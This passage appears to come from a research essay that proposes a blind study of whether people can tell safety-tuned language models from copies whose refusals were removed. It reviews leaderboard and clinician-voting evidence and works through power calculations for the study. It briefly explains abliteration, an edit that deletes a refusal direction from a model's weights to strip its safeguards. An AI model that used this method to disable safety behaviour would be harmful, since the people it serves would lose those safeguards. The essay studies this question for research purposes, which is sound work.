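Arena correctly answered that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points, identical models would finish at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer who published the better of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average without improving the model. Arena estimated the gain from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains based on a simulation, but the size of those gains depended on how much they assumed the versions would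 differ.

This double entry is the arena's closest equivalent to a placebo pair. The 17-point gap is nearly twice the largest loss that refusals would cause for a model with the average refusal rate in Pasch's data.

Private testing would affect a comparison if a hobbyist tried 20 uncensored copies in blind votes and reported only the winner, but not if the two models were chosen in advance.

Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more arena data can fit their models to voters' tastes. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge,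 so the result doesn't measure gains in the real arena.

That objection to the figure is fair, but the worry remains. A company that has studied millions of votes knows what voters like, and its chatbot may beat an independently trained uncensored model for that reason alone. A matched pair mostly avoids this problem, because the copy with refusals removed keeps whatever the original learned about pleasing voters.

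### Errors that voters don't punish

Even experts' votes are an incomplete guide to whether an answer is safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) covers 26,804 blind votes by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries, who compared 13 models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers could compare each clinician's vote with the same clinician's scores for both answers.

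Depending on the safety criterion, clinicians scored the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer scored no higher on any of the criteria.

Those figures include every case in which the two answers got equal scores, so they look worse than they are. The table separates these ties from real contradictions.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
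|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians gave the answers different scores for harmlessness, they chose the one they rated safer 93% of the time, and when their accuracy scores differed, they chose the one they rated more accurate 97% of the time. The title's claim that preferred answers are not safer is therefore too strong for individual votes, although clinicians may have scored an answer more generously because they had just chosen it.

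Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first group surface features, which understates their value, since a complete answer is often more useful to a doctor. Length is more worrying because winning answers tended to be longer, and clinicians found serious inaccuracies in 49.6% of the longer answers but 24.1% of the shorter ones. Longer answers may go with harder cases, which would explain some of that difference.

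Rankings can hide failures too. The model with the highest preference score failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the second most preferred failed in 7.2%. This comparison is rough because the models answered different cases. Refusals had almost no effect on the clinicians' votes, although they carried a heavy penalty in Pasch's data. But refusals were rare in the medical answers, so they could not have decided many comparisons.

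These voters were qualified to recognise a dangerous recommendation, and they scored accuracy as they voted. Most arena users lack that expertise and don't score accuracy, so they are more likely to miss errors, including any that removing refusals introduces.

Hiding the models' names would prevent voters from favoring a copy modified not to refuse just because it is called "uncensored". The copy could still win votes by writing longer answers or siding with the user, and its mistakes would count against it only when voters noticed them.

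## A test that could settle the question

A limited search found no published blind test in which people tried to tell a safety-tuned model from its uncensored copy. The search barely covered hobbyists' forums, so informal tests may exist. Researchers have run several similar blind comparisons, and a test of this question could borrow most of its methods from them.

### The nearest existing tests

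*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a blind comparison of safety-tuned and uncensored models. The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then trained other versions with up to 2,000 safety examples added. Two of the researchers compared answers on 50 prompts from each of three sets, without knowing which version wrote which answer. On ordinary instructions, they saw no big drop in quality from safety training. On harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", they often preferred the version without safety data because the others tended to refuse. The version without safety data was close to uncensored, giving unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

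These results fit the view that safety training does little to make a model worse for users, apart from refusals. But a test with 50 votes has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if judges favor one model about 70% of the time or more. The judges had also built the models and knew what to look for, and they picked the better answer but did not guess which model wrote it.

Developers have compared safety-trained models with helpful-only ones, which have no safety training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had crowdworkers chat with two of Anthropic's models at once and choose between answers marked A and B. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. In these blind comparisons, the workers found the helpful-only models more helpful, and more harmful, than models trained on human ratings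 of both qualities. But the safety-trained models were often evasive, and after one objectionable question they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The votes don't show how much of the difference came from this evasiveness and how much from ordinary answers.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) compared a helpful-only OpenAI model with two safety-trained versions. Evaluators saw the answers in random order without the models' names, but they labelled refusals rather than choosing a favourite. On 283 harmless prompts, the helpful-only model answered 98.1% of the time, a version trained on human safety ratings 84.7%, and one trained with automatically graded rules 97.0%. All three scored about the same on four tests of general ability. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) describes a similar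 exercise that included copies with refusal removed. Annotators who couldn't see the models' names marked each answer as a refusal or not.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four safety-tuned models with copies whose refusal behavior had been removed, using harmless but sensitive prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. On the hardest prompts, the copies had a larger advantage in languages with more refusals. On two easier sets, refusals hardly differed between languages, yet the copies' advantage still varied. When both models answered, the judge's choices depended mostly on which answer was more usable and complete.

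This suggests a loss beyond refusals, but its size is unclear. Yoon and colleagues measure the loss due to safety as the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the copy, and two identical models would score about 50% if ties were rare. They also checked the judge against human judgement, so people have probably compared some of these pairs. But that check was about which answer is more helpful, and people can agree on that without knowing which model is which.

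### Models, settings and prompts

The study needs two kinds of matched pair. The first is an open model and a copy with its refusals removed, which is easy to set up and resembles what people download. The second is a pair of models that researchers train from the same starting point, one with safety examples and one without. Only the second pair would reveal any general blandness caused by safety training, because removing refusals probably leaves that blandness in place. The researchers should use several model families, since the quality of edited copies varies widely.

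A third kind of copy would show whether people are noticing damage from the edit itself. The usual edit changes the model's weights to remove one "direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. Researchers could make a sham copy by removing a random direction instead. If people can tell the sham copy from the original as easily as they can tell the uncensored copy from the original, they are probably not noticing the missing refusals.

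Both models in a pair must run with the same compression, sampling settings, length limit and system prompt (the instructions an app gives a model before the user types anything). Wuhrmann and colleagues found that a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama 3.3's refusals on a sample of prompts. Researchers should also check that both models receive identical text, which would catch an outdated template like the one that spoiled one of Fafuła's runs.

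The prompts should fall into three groups:

- Ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe or a cover letter.
- Borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble dangerous requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.
- Sensitive prompts that are safe to study, such as a graphic murder scene for a novel or a summary of a violent court case. This group should leave out anything whose full answer could help someone cause serious harm, because the uncensored model would probably give that answer.

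Researchers should choose the prompts before seeing any answers. Wuhrmann and colleagues selected court passages for their severity, because a set built from refused prompts would depend on the models used to build it. They also sent each prompt three times, and found that chance accounted for 27% of the variation in whether a model refused. One answer per prompt would therefore give a poor estimate of how often a model refuses.

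### Three questions for three groups of people

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows a good way to run the voting. It compared two OpenAI models that differed only in their method of safety training. One had learned when to refuse, and the other had learned to help as far as it safely could. Three to five reviewers judged each of 2,000 pairs of answers, in random order and without the models' names. They rated each answer's safety, then chose the more helpful answer and the one that better balanced helpfulness and safety.

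The second model won on helpfulness by 53% to 30%, while the two were about equally safe. A change in safety training can therefore produce a clear preference in a blind test, at least on prompts about illicit behaviour. Both models were safety-trained, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with an uncensored one.

The proposed study should ask each question to a separate group, because people who have been looking for signs of censorship may start to dislike answers that contain them.

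The first group would take a discrimination test, in which they see one answer from each model for each prompt and pick the one from the model that never refuses. Half of them would study labelled examples first. The second group would hear nothing about censorship, and would choose the answer they prefer or say they have no preference. Some of their pairs would be placebos, with both answers from the same model.

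The third group, made up of experts, would score each answer by itself for accuracy, completeness and needless warnings. Ordinary voters can't replace them. In the earlier Anthropic study of helpful and harmless training, Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

### True, false and missing labels

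To measure the effect of expectations, the researchers would divide the preference group into three. One part would see no labels, another would see correct labels ("safety-tuned" and "uncensored"), and the third would see the same labels swapped. Suppose the copy's real advantage adds d percentage points to its share of votes, and the word "uncensored" adds e points to whichever answer carries it. Then the copy's share should be

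with true labels: 50 + d + e

with swapped labels: 50 + d − e

The average of the two shares minus 50 gives d, the copy's real advantage, and half the difference between the shares gives e, the label's effect. If the copy won 62% of votes with true labels and 42% with swapped ones, d would be 2 points and e would be 10. The copy should then win about 52% of votes without labels. A very different result would mean that the two effects can't simply be added together, perhaps because a label changes what people look for.

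This part of the study should use only prompts that both models answer, since a refusal from the model marked "uncensored" would reveal that the label was false. Each participant should see only one kind of labelling, and the researchers should explain the deception afterwards.

Morabito and colleagues used a similar crossed design, with nine people for each of 18 combinations of actual model and described model. Everyone had to answer three questions about the description before starting. The 162 participants were enough to detect a large effect on first impressions, but detecting a 2-point advantage would take thousands of votes.

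### How many trials it would take

Suppose people can identify a model only by its refusals and guess the rest of the time. Let r be the share of prompts that only one of the two models refuses. People are right on all of those prompts and on half of the others, so

proportion correct = r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.5 + r/2

The table applies this to refusal rates from several studies and to an assumed 30% rate for borderline prompts. For the OpenAI models, r is the gap between the safety-trained and helpful-only models' refusal rates. The fourth column gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of showing that people do better than guessing. The last column is for someone who sees answers to 50 prompts before deciding and knows that each model stays on the same side of the screen.

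| Case | r | Right on one pair | Trials needed | Right after 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model trained with rules | 1.1% | 50.6% | 63,000 | 72% |
| Average ethical refusal rate in Pasch's arena data | 2.66% | 51.3% | 11,000 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 on court texts | 6.8% | 53.4% | 1,700 | 99% |
| OpenAI model trained on human ratings | 13.4% | 56.7% | 430 | Over 99% |
| Borderline prompts (assumed) | 30% | 65% | 85 | Over 99% |

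If 2.66% of prompts draw a telltale refusal, a person who sends 50 prompts has about a 74% chance of seeing at least one. A short test could therefore find that people do little better than guessing, even if a regular user truthfully says the models are easy to tell apart.

Real refusals cluster by subject and language, so some users would see many and others none. When Wuhrmann and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for translations, it refused 13.6% of requests for French and 1.9% of requests for German. By the same formula, a French-speaking clerk would be right on about 57% of single pairs and a German-speaking clerk on about 51%.

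Testing for a preference takes a similar number of votes: about 780 for an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference, and about 4,900 for a 52% preference. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) detected a 52.4% preference in about 4,000 judgements, for texts with more of the words that human feedback had probably taught chatbots to overuse. The preference was 54.5% for pairs without the word "nuanced" but 46.6% for pairs with it. If one word can matter that much, the study needs many different prompts as well as many votes.

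A smaller test can easily miss a difference. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports 500 votes for each pair of models. Two of the models were trained on different sets of written principles. They scored 6 and 8 Elo points above the baseline model for helpfulness, equivalent to winning about 51% of votes against it, and the difference between the two was not significant. A test with 500 votes would detect a real 51% preference only about 7% of the time.

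These figures treat every vote as independent, but votes from the same person tend to be alike. If each person casts m votes and the correlation between them is ρ, then n votes are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 votes per person and a correlation of 0.05, 4,900 votes are worth about 2,500. The study should therefore recruit many people and ask each for only a few votes. Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from roughly 20 crowdworkers, which suits training a model better than estimating what the public prefers.

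Showing that there is no important difference requires an equivalence test. If people have no real preference, about 5,300 votes would give an 80% chance of showing that the copy's share of the votes lies between 48% and 52%. In a discrimination test, about 610 trials would give the same chance of showing that people are right less than 55% of the time (a d′ of 0.18). At two minutes each, the 5,300 votes would take under 180 hours, about a quarter of the time Surge AI's evaluators spent comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.

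### Which results would favour each position

The claim that safety tuning makes models noticeably worse for users would have strong support if voters preferred the uncensored model on ordinary prompts without labels, and experts found its answers at least as accurate. If people could only tell the models apart, that would not be enough, since they might notice a difference and not mind it.

If safety tuning makes a model only slightly worse apart from refusals, both equivalence tests should succeed on ordinary prompts, and the uncensored model should win only when the other refuses. If the label also had a large effect and the copy's real advantage were near zero, expectations would explain much of what users report.

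People who distrust blind votes would have a stronger case if the votes conflicted with expert scores. For example, the copy might win 55% of votes even though experts found more errors in its answers. Their case would be much weaker if votes and scores agreed across all three groups of prompts.

The two kinds of matched pair could also give different results. If people preferred the uncensored model in the specially trained pair but had no preference in the refusal-removed pair, safety training would make models less appealing in a way that downloading an "abliterated" copy does not fix.

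### Objections to the design

A short session can miss irritation that builds slowly. Someone who finds one warning to consult a professional sensible may feel insulted by the fiftieth. Some faults also appear only in long conversations, such as the evasiveness that Bai and colleagues saw spread from one objectionable question to later answers. In a second stage, people could use each model for two weeks in their own work, with the models' names hidden and their order randomized, then say which they would keep and which they think was uncensored.

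That stage would need few people to measure detection but many to measure preference. If people were right 87% of the time, a dozen participants would give an 80% chance of showing that people can tell the models apart. But each person gives only one final preference, so detecting a 55% preference would take about 780 people for a month each. The researchers should also ask participants to guess every day, because a guess made before the first refusal is better evidence of whether people can distinguish the models by their other answers.

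Enthusiasts may be bothered by things that paid volunteers don't care about, and they might also be better at noticing real differences. The study should therefore recruit some people who say they can tell the models apart, and let them write some of the prompts. If they succeed on ordinary prompts and other users do not, their complaint accurately describes their own experience but not that of most users.

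Training subjects could teach them to notice things they would otherwise ignore, so the researchers should report trained and untrained results separately. If trained subjects were right 65% of the time and untrained ones 51%, the models would differ in a way that most people miss in a single pair, though some might learn to see it through daily use.

Leaving out refused prompts may make the two models' answers look more alike than they are, because the safety-tuned model is probably most cautious on the subjects it sometimes refuses. To check for this, the researchers can give the model each prompt several times. When it refuses a prompt in one attempt and answers it in another, they can see whether that answer is more cautious than the uncensored model's.
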